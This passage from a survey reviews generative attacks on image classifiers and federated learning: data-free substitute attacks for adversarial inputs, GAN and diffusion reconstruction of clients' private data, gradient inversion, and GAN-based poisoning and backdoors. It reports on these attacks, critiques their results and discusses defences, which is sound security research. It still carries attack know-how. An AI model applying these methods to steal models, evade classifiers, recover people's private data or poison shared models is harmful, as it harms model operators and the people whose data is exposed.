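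The simple form has a practical weakness, which is that the generator may settle on a small range of images that cover only a few classes. Zhou and colleagues therefore gave it a separate branch of layers for each class and trained it on a longer loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_G=e^{-d(T(x),S(x))}+\alpha\,\text{CE}\big(S(x),n\big),\qquad x=G(z,n)$$

The first term is 1 when the models agree and falls towards 0 as they diverge (it is about 0.37 when $d=1$ and 0.05 when $d=3$). Zhou and colleagues chose this form to keep training stable. The second term, in which $n$ is a randomly chosen class and CE is the cross-entropy, penalises the generator if the substitute does not classify the image as $n$. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.2. Using the victim's classification would be better, but the generator would then need the victim's gradient. Zhou and colleagues use the substitute's classification because its outputs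 gradually approach the victim's.

The generator's work ends when the substitute is ready. Its images have served as queries and training data, and the attacker makes the adversarial inputs by applying a standard gradient method to the substitute. One such method, BIM, starts from a real image with true label $y$ and repeats the step

$$x'\leftarrow\text{clip}_\epsilon\Big(x'+a\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'}\mathcal{L}(S(x'),y)\big)\Big)$$

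Each step moves every pixel by $a$ in the direction that raises the substitute's loss, and clipping keeps the total change within $\epsilon$. PGD is closely related to BIM, and FGSM takes only one step. The attacker then submits the altered image to the victim.

So even a "data-free" attacker needs a real image at this last stage. Getting one is rarely difficult, since someone who wants a model to misread a particular stop sign can presumably photograph it.

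### What DaST achieved

Zhou and colleagues compared DaST with a substitute trained on real images. The table gives the share of BIM inputs that the victim assigned to any wrong class.

| Victim | Substitute trained on real images | DaST, victim returns probabilities | DaST, victim returns labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 85.70% | 96.36% | 64.61% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 59.18% | 59.71% | 28.42% |
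| MNIST model on Microsoft Azure | 66.25% | 96.42% | 98.35% |

When the victim returned probabilities, DaST did at least as well as the substitute trained on real images. Making the victim give one particular wrong answer is harder. On the small MNIST network, this succeeded 57.22% of the time when the victim returned probabilities and 29.18% when it returned only labels. The changes to the MNIST images were also fairly large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the changes were about 0.17 per pixel (root mean square), which people could probably see. For CIFAR-10 the figure is about 0.02.

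The CIFAR-10 substitute classified only 25.15% of test images correctly, where guessing would get 10%, yet its adversarial inputs fooled the victim about as often as those from a network trained on the real data. An evasion attacker can therefore succeed with a substitute that would be nearly worthless as a stolen copy of the model. Model extraction uses much the same procedure, but its aim is to copy the model, so it has to be judged by how well the copy performs the victim's task.

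The success rate depended heavily on the choice of substitute network. The CIFAR-10 substitute in the table is a ResNet-50. The success rate was 31.70% with a ResNet-18 and 93.13% with a VGG-13, which belongs to the same family as the victim. An attacker who cannot see the victim's architecture would not know which one to pick, and trying several takes more queries.

The Azure result comes from a real online service, but Zhou and colleagues deployed the model themselves, using the example from Azure's machine-learning tutorial. The model was weak, with an accuracy of 91.93% on MNIST. Zhou and colleagues think labels worked better than probabilities here because the model's weakness led the substitute trained on probabilities to overfit.

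The label-only attack on Azure took 20 million queries before its success rate levelled off, while the version with probabilities took 2 million. After that, new adversarial inputs needed no further queries. Zhou and colleagues compare this with the Boundary Attack, which has no substitute model and repeatedly queries the victim with variations of one image. The Boundary Attack succeeded every time and used about 671 queries per image. At that rate, 20 million queries would produce nearly 30,000 adversarial images, so label-only DaST saves queries only for an attacker who wants more than that. Zhou and colleagues add that DaST's queries are harder to trace because they are all different images, rather than hundreds of near-copies of one.

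### Making the substitute learn faster

Wang and colleagues criticised DaST for using one fixed substitute network against every victim and for assuming that the attacker knows the number of classes. (The second criticism matters mostly when the victim returns only labels, since a full list of probabilities shows how many classes there are.) Their method, DST, starts with a ResNet-34 and adds a small gate to each block of layers. During training, the gates control which blocks are used and which are skipped, so the substitute's structure can adapt to the victim.

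DST also gets more out of each batch of queries. Besides matching the victim's answers one by one, the substitute has to match the distances between them. If the victim gives nearly the same probabilities for two synthetic images, the substitute should do so too. For a batch of $B$ images, with answers $t_j$ from the victim and $s_j$ from the substitute, the measure of disagreement becomes

$$d=\alpha_1\sum_{j=1}^{B}\text{KL}(t_j,s_j)+\alpha_2\,\text{MSE}(A^T,A^S)$$

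where KL measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, MSE is the mean squared error, and $A^T$ and $A^S$ are tables of the distances between every pair of answers. The same measure, with opposite signs, trains the substitute and the generator.

Wang and colleagues tested several methods under the same conditions, using PGD and a victim model that returned probabilities. Cosine-UAP is most likely the 2021 universal perturbation that Huang and colleagues cite. MAZE is a model-stealing method that estimates the victim model's gradient from its outputs for slightly different queries. The last column gives the training queries used against the Azure model.

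| Method | MNIST, VGG-16 | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Training queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD-UAP | 29.54% | 16.43% | 14.90% | 8.93% | – |
| Cosine-UAP | 35.11% | 23.44% | 17.83% | 11.96% | – |
| DaST | 60.38% | 56.25% | 27.32% | 26.85% | 20 million |
| MAZE | 67.68% | 50.13% | 24.83% | 25.40% | 30 million |
| DST | 72.49% | 58.21% | 31.39% | 32.28% | 9 million |

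The universal perturbations did much worse than the substitutes, as expected, since one fixed pattern has to work on every image. DST beat DaST by only about two points on CIFAR-10, and the saving in queries seems the more important improvement. All the methods performed poorly on the tasks with more classes, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200).

In the second of the two papers that Huang and colleagues cite, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) optimised the generator and the substitute independently instead of jointly, so that the substitute would converge on the victim more steadily. This account comes from *Latent Code Augmentation Based on Stable Diffusion for Data-free Substitute Attacks* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2023), whose own attack does not train the generator at all.

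### A generator that needs no training

A GAN-based attacker has to train a new generator for every victim model, and early on, many of its queries are poor images. Shao and colleagues instead used Stable Diffusion, a publicly available text-to-image model, without changing its weights.

When prompted with just the class names, Stable Diffusion produced drawings, close-ups and pictures of text, and for some classes the victim recognised fewer than 10% of the images. Shao and colleagues therefore query the victim twice about each image, with and without a little added noise. They keep the image if the output hardly changes, on the theory that a model's output is more stable for images like those it was trained on. This is a form of membership inference, a privacy attack that tries to tell whether a particular record was in the training set, but here it is used only to select useful images.

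The attacker can train a substitute for the victim model starting from ten images per class. The attacker converts these images into Stable Diffusion's latent codes, then shifts, crops and mixes the codes to generate similar but varied images. The victim labels the generated images, and the attacker trains the substitute on them. When the victim returned probabilities, the first stage took 389 queries for CIFAR-10 and 5,100 for CIFAR-100.

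Shao and colleagues gave each method 500,000 queries on CIFAR-10 and a million on CIFAR-100. With PGD, their method fooled a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 90.29% of the time, compared with 54.93% for DST and 49.40% for DaST. Against a CIFAR-100 ResNet-50, it succeeded 97.82% of the time, compared with 31.63% for DST and 26.41% for DaST. Most of this advantage comes from mixing codes. In a similar CIFAR-100 test with BIM, class-name prompts alone reached 60.85%, the selected images 65.51%, and the full method 97.59%. Making the model give a chosen wrong answer remained much harder, with a success rate of 51.63% on CIFAR-100 and 26.79% on Tiny ImageNet.

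With enough queries, the method even did better than a substitute trained on the victim's own training set. Shao and colleagues attribute this to the training set having only 50,000 images, whereas Stable Diffusion can keep generating new ones.

The attack is called data-free because nobody trained or fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the victim's data. But the attacker needs the class names and a generator already trained on a huge collection of web images, which surely includes many pictures of CIFAR-10 classes such as cats and lorries. It is unclear whether the method would work on scans of a rare disease, since Stable Diffusion's training data may contain few suitable images.

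Shao and colleagues report 54.93% for DST, exactly the figure Wang and colleagues had reported for the same kind of victim, yet they also write that DST needs over 9 million queries to do fairly well. It is unclear why a budget of 500,000 queries made no difference. One of their tables gives DST's success rate with BIM as 78.54% and MAZE's as 90.97%, while another gives the reverse, so one of the tables must have its labels wrong. These inconsistencies make the exact margins over earlier methods doubtful, but the gap on CIFAR-100 is too large for an error of this size to explain.

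### Comparing success rates across papers

Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, collected the published results of 20 attacks, including DaST. They did not rerun the attacks, so their DaST figures are Zhou and colleagues' own. They also list two of the MNIST results (29.18% and 57.22%) as if any wrong answer had counted, when the attack had to produce a chosen one. Wang and colleagues and Shao and colleagues tested DaST, which is the nearest thing to a check on it, but both groups were promoting a rival method.

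Mahmood and Rathbun explain why success rates from different papers are hard to compare. They ask whether a success requires a wrong answer, a limited number of queries and a limited change to the image. DaST's success rates meet the first and third conditions, but were measured with no limit on queries. In one of their examples, the reported success rate is 100% for an attack called ZO-ADMM and only 92.2% for another called Square, but ZO-ADMM's rate was measured with no limit on the change to the image.

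Mahmood and Rathbun conclude that transfer attacks succeed less often than the best attacks that query the victim about each image. On CIFAR-10, a transfer attack with access to all the training data succeeded 74% of the time, while RayS, which needs only labels, succeeded 99.8% of the time with about 793 queries per image. Substitute training therefore makes most sense for an attacker who wants many adversarial inputs or cannot query the victim during the attack.

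### Defences

An operator could return only labels, without probabilities. This roughly halved DST's success rate on one MNIST victim model, from 70.48% to 36.22%, but on CIFAR-100 it only reduced the rate from 31.39% to 25.83%. On CIFAR-10, Shao and colleagues' attack succeeded almost as often with labels alone (90.65%) as with probabilities (93.33%). On the Azure model, both DaST and DST did better with labels alone.

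Platforms can also limit queries, and Wang and colleagues note that many already count them by internet address. A limit in the low millions would have stopped label-only DaST, but not Shao and colleagues' method, which reached about 90% on CIFAR-10 after some 200,000 queries. Suya and colleagues describe a case where no such limit applies because the attacker has the model on their own hardware, inside a sealed part of the processor that hides its weights but answers any number of queries.

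A defender can also use the attackers' technique. In *Data-free Defense of Black Box Models Against Adversarial Attacks*, Nayak and Khatri (2022) consider a defender who has neither the model's weights nor its training data. The defender makes synthetic images with a generative model, trains a substitute by model stealing, and uses the substitute to build a filter that goes in front of the real model. The filter breaks each image into wavelet coefficients, which describe its coarse and fine detail, keeps only the most important ones, and passes the result through a network that restores the image. On CIFAR-10, the filter raised accuracy under a strong attack by 38.98% when the attacker used one substitute and by 32.01% when the attacker used another. Both of the attackers' substitutes were similar in architecture to the real model and were trained with the defender's own stealing method.

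These experiments, from 2020 to 2023, mostly used small image classifiers and are weak evidence about much larger models.

None of these attacks changes the victim's weights. Even 20 million queries leave them unchanged unless the operator also trains the model on what users send in. The model still classifies every unaltered image the same way, and to cause an error the attacker has to alter an input and get it to the model. For this reason, Suya and colleagues restrict their survey to attacks at prediction time, leaving out victims that change during the attack or that someone may have poisoned. A federated client, however, does not need a substitute model and can change the victim itself.

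## Generators that reconstruct private training data

A federated client can use the global model as a discriminator and train a generator to produce samples that resemble the other clients' data. The server has an advantage over clients because in ordinary federated learning it also receives each client's update separately. Since the first such attack in 2017, researchers have disagreed about how much a client or server can recover. Much of the disagreement is about whether a generated image shows someone's actual record or only a typical member of the class.

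### A client that imitates another client's class

Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017), in *Deep Models Under the GAN*, presented what they believed was the first malicious use of a GAN. They attacked collaborative deep learning, which is closely related to federated learning. Its participants take turns training a shared model and may upload only some of their changes. The attacker is an ordinary participant with no control over the server. All participants agree on the network and the labels beforehand, so the attacker knows that a class exists but not necessarily what is in it. In one of their examples, the label is the meaningless string "jj3h221f", and the attacker learns from the generated pictures that the class contains animals, probably horses.

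In the simplest case, the victim has images of classes $a$ and $b$. The attacker has images of $b$, claims to have a further class $c$, and wants to know what $a$ looks like. Once the shared model is reasonably accurate, the attack repeats these steps:

1. The victim downloads the model, trains it on $a$ and $b$, and uploads the changes.
2. The attacker downloads the model and makes a private copy to use as the discriminator.
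3. The attacker trains a generator to make images that the copy classifies as $a$.
4. The attacker labels these images $c$, trains the local model on them together with the real images of $b$, and uploads the changes.

After the last step, the shared model tends to classify images resembling $a$ as $c$. The victim's next round of training corrects this by strengthening whatever distinguishes the real images of $a$ from the generated ones. The attacker then downloads the corrected model and uses it to improve the generator.

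The false label gives the classifier the output that it otherwise lacks as a discriminator, for whether an image is real. If $p_a$ and $p_c$ are the shared model's probabilities for the two classes, the victim and the attacker together train it towards

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{victim}}[\log p_a(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log p_c(G(z))]$$

while the attacker privately trains the generator to raise $\log p_a(G(z))$. This is the GAN objective with $a$ in place of "real" and $c$ in place of "fake". The victim does half the work of training the discriminator, using the private images. Step 4 is also a form of data poisoning, though here the wrong labels are a means of getting information and any harm to the model is a side effect.

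In the MNIST experiments, one participant had the digits 0 to 4 and the attacker had 5 to 9 plus the false class. The generated digits were recognisable even when both sides exchanged only 10% of the parameters. After 50 passes through the data, the images were much clearer with the false class than without it. Hitaj and colleagues noticed that the generator began to produce good images once the shared model's accuracy reached about 80%.

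The experiments also used the AT&T faces, a set of 400 greyscale photographs of 40 people. In the largest test, each of 40 honest participants had the photographs of one person, and the attacker had no data. The generator still produced a recognisable likeness of the target. The evidence for these results is generated images printed next to real ones, with no numerical measure of similarity.

### What differential privacy protects

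Some of these tests included a defence. Differential privacy adds random noise to a computation so that its result depends very little on any one contribution. In its basic form, a procedure $M$ satisfies it with privacy budget $\varepsilon$ if

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

for every set of outcomes $S$ and any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one contribution. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, including or removing that contribution can change the probability of an outcome by at most about 1%. With $\varepsilon=10$, it can change it by a factor of about 22,000.

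Hitaj and colleagues found that the attack still worked with privacy budgets of 100 and 10 for each uploaded parameter, though training took longer. At 0.01 per parameter, the generator failed, but the shared model also learned nothing. They concluded that the attack succeeds whenever the model learns.

The first two budgets offer almost no protection. A factor of 22,000 for a single parameter is very loose, and the budgets add up over a network of roughly 100,000 parameters. Hitaj and colleagues concede that the effect of differential privacy at these settings "may be questionable". They took the settings from an earlier proposal that they wanted to test, so the experiment shows that this proposal was inadequate, but it provides little evidence about moderate budgets, which they did not try. They argue that the attack would also work with a newer technique that can bring $\varepsilon$ down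 to a single digit.

Their argument for this depends on what counts as "one contribution". Under record-level protection, $D$ and $D'$ differ in a single record, such as one photograph of Alice. The guarantee hides whether that photograph was in the training set, but not what all of Alice's photographs have in common. A face-recognition model has to learn these common features, and the generator extracts them. A synthetic picture of Alice that matches none of her photographs therefore violates no record-level guarantee, even if it is a very good likeness.

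Under user-level protection, $D$ and $D'$ differ in everything that one user contributes. Hitaj and colleagues agree that this would stop their attack, but did not know how to build a working system with it. When only one user has examples of a class, the model can hardly learn to recognise that class, because it has to come out nearly the same whether or not that user takes part.

User-level protection also needs many users. In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) tried to train a gender classifier with it, but the model did not converge with any number of participants up to 30. The noise required shrinks as the number of users grows. They expected reasonable accuracy only with about as many users as the language model on which the method was developed, which had thousands. The protection may therefore suit a network of phones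 but not a small group of hospitals.

### Whose face is it?

Melis and colleagues did not think that Hitaj's attack recovered training data. It produces class representatives, which resemble the training records only when all members of the class look alike. This is the case in MNIST, where handwritten 9s resemble one another, and in the AT&T faces, where each class contains pictures of one person. A convincing generated image for either dataset is therefore weak evidence that the generator has found anything specific to the victim's records.

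The researchers illustrated this with a GAN attack on a gender classifier, where the class "female" covers many different women. The images showed a generic female face and did not reveal whether any particular woman was in the training set. The researchers knew of no evidence that Hitaj's method could even distinguish a training record from another member of the same class.

Melis and colleagues count an attack as a privacy violation only if the attacker learns more about the training records than about other members of the same class. A useful classifier has to contain information about its classes, and they doubt that anyone could or should hide it. They also object that the attack requires one participant to hold all the data for the target class, and they knew of no real system where that happens.

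Hitaj and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, saying that the results "may or may not be regarded as privacy violations", depending on the data. An attacker who targets a class of ordinary medical records sees invented patients and may learn nothing of interest. But when a class consists of one person's face, the class representative is a picture of that person, which can violate her privacy even though it is not one of her own photographs. The objection therefore seems right about most classification tasks but weaker for models whose classes are individual people.

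More specific information can leak without any generator. Melis and colleagues trained a classifier on changes in the shared model to detect properties of other participants' data that were unrelated to the task. In one test, where the shared model was a gender classifier, the attack detected almost perfectly when a participant with photographs of a particular person joined the training. The attacker needed other photographs of that person to train on.

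### A server that singles out one client

An attacking client sees only the combined effect of everyone's training, which limits how far it can single out one victim. In *Beyond Inferring Class Representatives*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2018; not the Wang of *DST*) make the server the attacker instead. Their method, mGAN-AI, is meant to recover what distinguishes one client's data from everyone else's, even when several clients hold the same classes.

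The discriminator shares all its layers except the last with the global model. Its three outputs predict whether an image is real, which class it belongs to, and whether it comes from the victim. At the start of each round, the server sets the discriminator's weights to those of the global model plus the victim's update, which biases it towards the victim's data. The server then trains the generator to produce images of a requested class that appear real and typical of the victim.

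The server needs examples to train these outputs and does not have the clients' images. For the real-or-fake output, it uses an auxiliary dataset, such as the test set that it keeps for checking the global model. For the identity output, it estimates each client's data from that client's update. Starting from noise, it adjusts a set of images $X_k$ until training the global model on them would produce nearly the same update $u^k$ as client $k$ sent:

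$$\min_{X_k}\;\big\|u^k-u^{X_k}\big\|_2+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{TV}(X_k)$$

The last term penalises large differences between neighbouring pixels, which makes the images smoother. The resulting images are rough, but the discriminator can use them to distinguish the victim from the other clients.

In the passive version, the server follows the protocol and only analyses what it receives. In the active version, the server sends the victim a copy of the model that no other client trains, so that copy reflects only the victim's data.

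Wang and colleagues gave the victim's data a distinctive feature to see if the generator would reproduce it. On MNIST, ten clients each had 100 digits from three classes, and the victim's digits were rotated. The generated digits showed the same rotation. On the AT&T faces, the victim had pictures of two people wearing glasses, while other clients had pictures of the same people without glasses. The generator produced clear images of the two people wearing glasses, but badly distorted images of people who were not in the victim's data.

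This partly answers Melis's objection, since glasses are not a feature of the class as a whole. However, Wang and colleagues claim to recover a client's records, which would be a stronger result. The auxiliary data should resemble the data of all clients together, so with only 40 people in the dataset, the server may well have already had pictures of the same faces. In that case, it may have learned little from the updates beyond who was wearing glasses. The features were also chosen to be conspicuous.

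One experiment with 20 clients and the AT&T faces compared several attacks by inception score, which is higher for generated images that are varied and easy to classify. "Model inversion" here means adjusting an image directly until the model assigns it to the target class with high confidence.

| Images | Inception score |
|---|---|
| Real photographs | 1.55 |
| mGAN-AI, passive | 1.42 |
| mGAN-AI, active | 1.61 |
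| Hitaj's attack | 1.18 |
| Model inversion | 1.01 |

The active version of mGAN-AI scored higher than the real photographs, so the score does not measure how closely the reconstructions match anyone's data. Hitaj's attack did not converge, although it had worked with 41 participants in the original paper. Wang and colleagues explain that the server in federated learning averages the updates, which dilutes the effect of the false label, and that an ordinary client cannot add an extra class to the shared model. Hitaj's attack also made the global model's accuracy drop and swing from round to round, whereas passive mGAN-AI had no effect on accuracy and the active version lowered it slightly.

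mGAN-AI requires each client's individual update in readable form. Secure aggregation would prevent this access, but it would also keep the server from filtering out harmful updates. It does not stop Hitaj's attack, because a client receives the finished global model either way. The mGAN-AI group later published a longer journal article on the subject, *Analyzing User-Level Privacy Attack Against Federated Learning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2020).

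### Synthetic data for membership inference

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and only wants to know whether it was in the training set. A common method is to train a second classifier on the target model's responses to records that were in the training set and records that were not. A federated client has few examples for training this classifier, because it knows only its own data.

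In *GAN Enhanced Membership Inference* (2020), the attacker is a participant who trains a GAN to produce additional, more varied data for the attack classifier. The GAN only supports the classifier, so the attack's success does not depend on whether the generated samples resemble a particular victim's records. The paper reports an attack accuracy of "98", presumably a percentage, and, based on its experiments, attributes vulnerability to the attack to data diversity and overfitting.

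Even with 98% accuracy, the classifier could be wrong about most of the records it flags as training data. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 candidate records were in the training set and that the classifier is 98% accurate on both members and non-members. It would correctly flag 98 members but also flag 198 non-members, so about two thirds of the flagged records would be wrong.

### Working backwards from a gradient

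The server can also try to recover the individual records behind an update. In the simplest federated setting, a client calculates one gradient on a small batch of data and sends it to the server. Gradient inversion is the attempt to find data that would have produced that gradient.

A single linear layer shows why this can work. If the layer computes $y=Wx+b$, the chain rule gives, for neuron $i$,

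$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial W_i}=\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial y_i}\,x\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial b_i}=\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial y_i}$$

Dividing the first by the second gives the exact input, $x$, only when a single image activates the neuron, as Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*. If two images activate it, the result is a mixture of both.

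In deeper networks, the server usually has to search. Given the gradient $g$ from the client, it looks for an input that solves

$$\min_{x}\;d\big(\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),y),\,g\big)+\lambda R(x)$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two gradients and $R$ penalises implausible images. The rough estimates in mGAN-AI come from a search of this kind. The label $y$ is usually the easy part, since the attacker can often read it off the gradient of the last layer.

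Very different images can produce the same gradient, even in a large network, so the attacker needs prior knowledge of what the data are like. Early attackers assumed that images are smooth. According to *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021), this assumption was enough to reconstruct batches of up to 100 low-resolution images or a single high-resolution one.

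*Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) uses a generator as the prior. Its method, GIAS, starts with a generator $G_w$ already trained on similar data and searches for the input $z$ whose image $G_w(z)$ gives the target gradient. This involves far fewer values than searching for the pixels directly. A 256 by 256 colour image has 196,608 values, while the paper mentions a generator for such images whose input has 8,192. The search is also limited to images that are plausible under the generator.

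No generator can reproduce every photograph exactly, so searching over $z$ soon stops improving the reconstruction. GIAS then holds $z$ fixed and adjusts the generator's weights $w$ separately for each image, which lets it reach images outside the generator's original range. Adjusting the weights first, or adjusting $z$ and $w$ together, would lose the benefit of the smaller search over $z$.

The main test used batches of four ImageNet pictures, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, and a classifier with random weights. Better reconstructions have a higher PSNR, which measures pixel accuracy in decibels, and a lower LPIPS, which measures perceived difference. In some rows, the attack also uses batch-normalisation statistics, which are averages and variances from inside the network that clients in some systems send with their gradients.

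| What the attacker searches over | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 13.78 | 0.438 |
| Generator's input | 14.27 | 0.323 |
| Generator's input, then its weights (GIAS) | 15.58 | 0.302 |
| Pixels, with batch statistics | 15.52 | 0.365 |
| GIAS, with batch statistics | 16.31 | 0.286 |

GIAS reconstructed pixels about as accurately as an attacker who had the exact statistics of the batch. The images are still rough, since a PSNR of 13.78 corresponds to a typical error of about 20% of the range from black to white, and 15.58 to about 17%.

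The generator helped more when conditions were harder. With batches of 32, or with only the largest 1% of the gradient's entries, GIAS did about as well as the pixel search did with batches of 4. GIAS still worked with moderate noise in the gradient, but ten times as much noise removed most of the generator's advantage.

An attacker who has no suitable generator may be able to train one from the gradients. Jeon and colleagues collected four rounds of gradients from 200 clients, computed on small face images, and trained a single generator to help reproduce all of them. The generator gradually began to produce plausible faces, and it gave better reconstructions than a generator trained on CIFAR-10. Searching only the inputs of the CIFAR-10 generator failed completely on faces.

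### How much comes from the gradient

A pretrained generator can produce a convincing image without the victim's data. Guo and colleagues tested this with GGL, a 2022 attack that searches only over the generator's input. When they replaced the real gradients with random noise but gave the attack the correct labels, it still produced images similar in subject to the private ones.

GGL had therefore been given the class of the private image, such as a breed of dog, and had generated an image of that class. Melis's objection also applies to this different kind of attack. GGL had seemed robust to larger batches, more local training and better-trained models because its output hardly depended on the gradient. When the private images came from CIFAR-100, which looks quite unlike the generator's ImageNet training data, the results did not even show similar subjects.

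This finding may not hold for GIAS, which also adjusts the generator's weights. Its reconstructions became less accurate with larger batches and noisier gradients, so the gradient must have contributed something. But the main comparison by Jeon and colleagues doesn't include a test with a meaningless gradient, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the client's images and how much from general information about what such images look like.

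Two other approaches in the evaluation did recover pixels rather than just the subject. CI-Net trains a generator from scratch for the images under attack. It worked only when the classifier used the sigmoid activation function, which is nearly linear over the values that occurred in the network. Few current models use sigmoid. LTI trains a network to turn gradients directly into images, but the attacker needs a separate dataset resembling the client's, and even with one the images were poor. Guo and colleagues conclude that attacks with generators pose a minimal threat to federated learning. Their tests used 64 images from each dataset and one representative of each approach, so stronger versions may do better.

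### Realistic batches and local training

Most attackers in these papers receive one gradient computed on one small batch, but real clients usually train for longer. In *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) write the number of local steps as $U=EN/B$, where $E$ is the number of passes through the data, $N$ the number of records and $B$ the batch size. A client with 500 photographs, a batch size of 50 and five passes takes 50 steps before sending anything.

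The server then sees only the start and the end of the path. *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (2026) writes the difference as

$$w_0-w_T=\eta\sum_{\tau=0}^{T-1}\nabla_w\mathcal{L}(f_{w_\tau}(X),Y)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of each step and $T$ is the number of steps. Each gradient in the sum belongs to a different set of weights, and all the sets between the first and the last stay on the client's device. An attacker who treats the sum as one gradient calculated at $w_0$ is trying to match the wrong quantity, and the error grows with every step.

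Guo and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-100 with an attack that has no generator. The clients made five passes over their data in batches of 16. The reconstructions had a PSNR of 14.85 when the server knew the clients' settings and simulated their training, 12.22 when it had to guess the settings, and 11.03 when it ignored the local steps. The last figure corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 28%. Servers often set the clients' training schedule, so the first case may be plausible, but even its images were unsatisfactory.

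The same attack also works less well when the images in a batch share a class. With four CIFAR-10 images from four different classes, it reached a PSNR of 22.03, but with four from one class it reached only 14.03, because images of the same class produce similar gradients and are hard to separate. Federated clients often have data from just a few classes, which would give them some protection against this attack.

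Inversion also gets harder as the model improves. Du and colleagues found that it worked only in the early stages of training, and Guo and colleagues got worse results on trained models. Jeon and colleagues used random weights, which favours the attacker. This limitation offers little reassurance to clients who take part from the start, since a model trained from scratch has to pass through those early stages.

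Some newer evaluations still use conditions that make the attack easy. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) mostly tests single images and single steps, on targets chosen for their vulnerability. Its results are therefore an upper bound on leakage rather than an estimate for a typical client.

However, local training does not reliably defend against every kind of inversion. The attack in *No More Guessing* (2026), which uses no generator, isolates individual records between parallel planes in the space of possible inputs. In tests on a client that trained for several steps on 1,024 records from a census income dataset, it recovered at least 25% of the records perfectly, and more than half in most settings. Local training did cause some false detections, but the result shows that findings about blurry pictures do not necessarily carry over to other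 data, such as tables.

### Newer generators and smaller updates

Recent attackers have replaced GANs with diffusion models. *GUIDE* (2025) describes two ways to do this. The client's gradient can steer the diffusion model at every denoising step, or an ordinary inversion attack can produce a noisy reconstruction that the diffusion model then cleans up. *GUIDE* uses the second method. A more powerful generator can fill in more convincing detail, but that detail may come from the generator's own training data, so a test with meaningless gradients would be at least as important here as it was for GGL.

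Clients have also begun to send fewer gradients by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a large pretrained model unchanged and trains only a small set of added weights. The server receives gradients only for those weights. Guo and colleagues attacked LoRA-tuned vision transformers, a common type of image model. They reconstructed small images, such as those in CIFAR-10, but failed on full-size ImageNet images. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) presents a generative attack, built on GIAS, on the same kind of model.

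### Defences against reconstruction

Clients can make gradient inversion harder with fairly ordinary measures. Guo and colleagues recommend larger batches, several local steps, more complex networks and no sigmoid activations. Du and colleagues describe gradient inversion as "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". They found that clients could defend well against the strongest attacks they tested, while preserving the model's accuracy, by simply processing the gradient before sending it, for example by rounding its values more coarsely.

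Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, showed that previously published attacks were impractical when clients updated their batch-normalisation statistics during training. But they also presented a new attack that worked in that setting.

Under secure aggregation, the server has to match the sum of all the clients' updates, which is like inverting one very large batch. A server that breaks the protocol may avoid this problem. Guo and colleagues describe LOKI, in which the server gives each client a slightly different model so that it can separate their contributions. They also tested Robbing the Fed, in which the server inserts a specially designed layer at the front of the network. This attack recovered 60 out of 64 CIFAR-10 images exactly from a single batch, without a generator or a search.

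A client can detect such tampering if it looks for it. *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes a statistical check of the model's parameters before local training and argues that, with checks like this, malicious servers are not a serious threat to practical systems. The active version of mGAN-AI might be harder to catch this way. It sends the victim a separate model produced by ordinary training, so the weights may look normal, and the victim would have to compare models with other clients to discover that theirs were different.

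## Targeted federated poisoning with imitated samples

A client that can generate images of another client's class can also use them to poison the shared model. Hitaj and colleagues mislabelled their generated images to learn more about the victim's data, which caused errors in the shared model as a side effect. In *Poisoning attack in federated learning using generative adversarial nets* (2019), Zhang, Chen and colleagues aimed to cause such errors. Huang and colleagues cite this paper and its successor, *PoisonGAN* (2021), as their examples of targeted attacks that use a generator.

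Both papers are closed access. Their public abstracts and later researchers' descriptions agree on how the attack works, but they contain few numbers.

### The two stages

The attacker joins as an ordinary client and at first behaves like one. Each round, the server sends a new global model, which the attacker uses as the discriminator to train a generator. The generator gradually learns to produce what Zhang and colleagues call prototypical samples of the other participants' data, which the attacker does not have. The attacker then gives these samples a wrong label, trains the local model on them, scales up the update and sends it to the server.

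In outline, the attacker solves two problems. Let $v$ be the victim class, $t$ the wrong answer that the attacker wants, and $p_c(x)$ the model's probability that image $x$ belongs to class $c$. The attacker first holds the model fixed and trains the generator:

$$\max_G\;\mathbb{E}_z[\log p_v(G(z))]$$

Then the attacker holds the generator fixed and trains the model's weights $\theta$:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_z[\log p_t(G(z))]$$

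The same images are therefore $v$ in the first problem and $t$ in the second. An attacker who wants the rest of the model to keep working would also train on correctly labelled data. Hitaj's attack used an extra false class to make its images realistic. The first formula has no equivalent, and the two abstracts do not mention one.

Zhang and colleagues report that the global model reached more than 80% accuracy on both the "poisoning task" (making the chosen error) and the main task. Without the accuracy of an unattacked model, it is hard to tell how much the attack lowered main-task accuracy. A result near 80% would be an obvious drop on MNIST, where even small networks usually exceed 94%, but it might not be on CIFAR-10.

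*PoisonGAN* applies the idea to edge computing, in which devices such as sensors process data close to where they collect it. Its first stage, Data_Gen, generates samples that the attacker uses either for label flipping, as above, or to plant a backdoor. The abstract describes both attacks as effective but gives no success rates.

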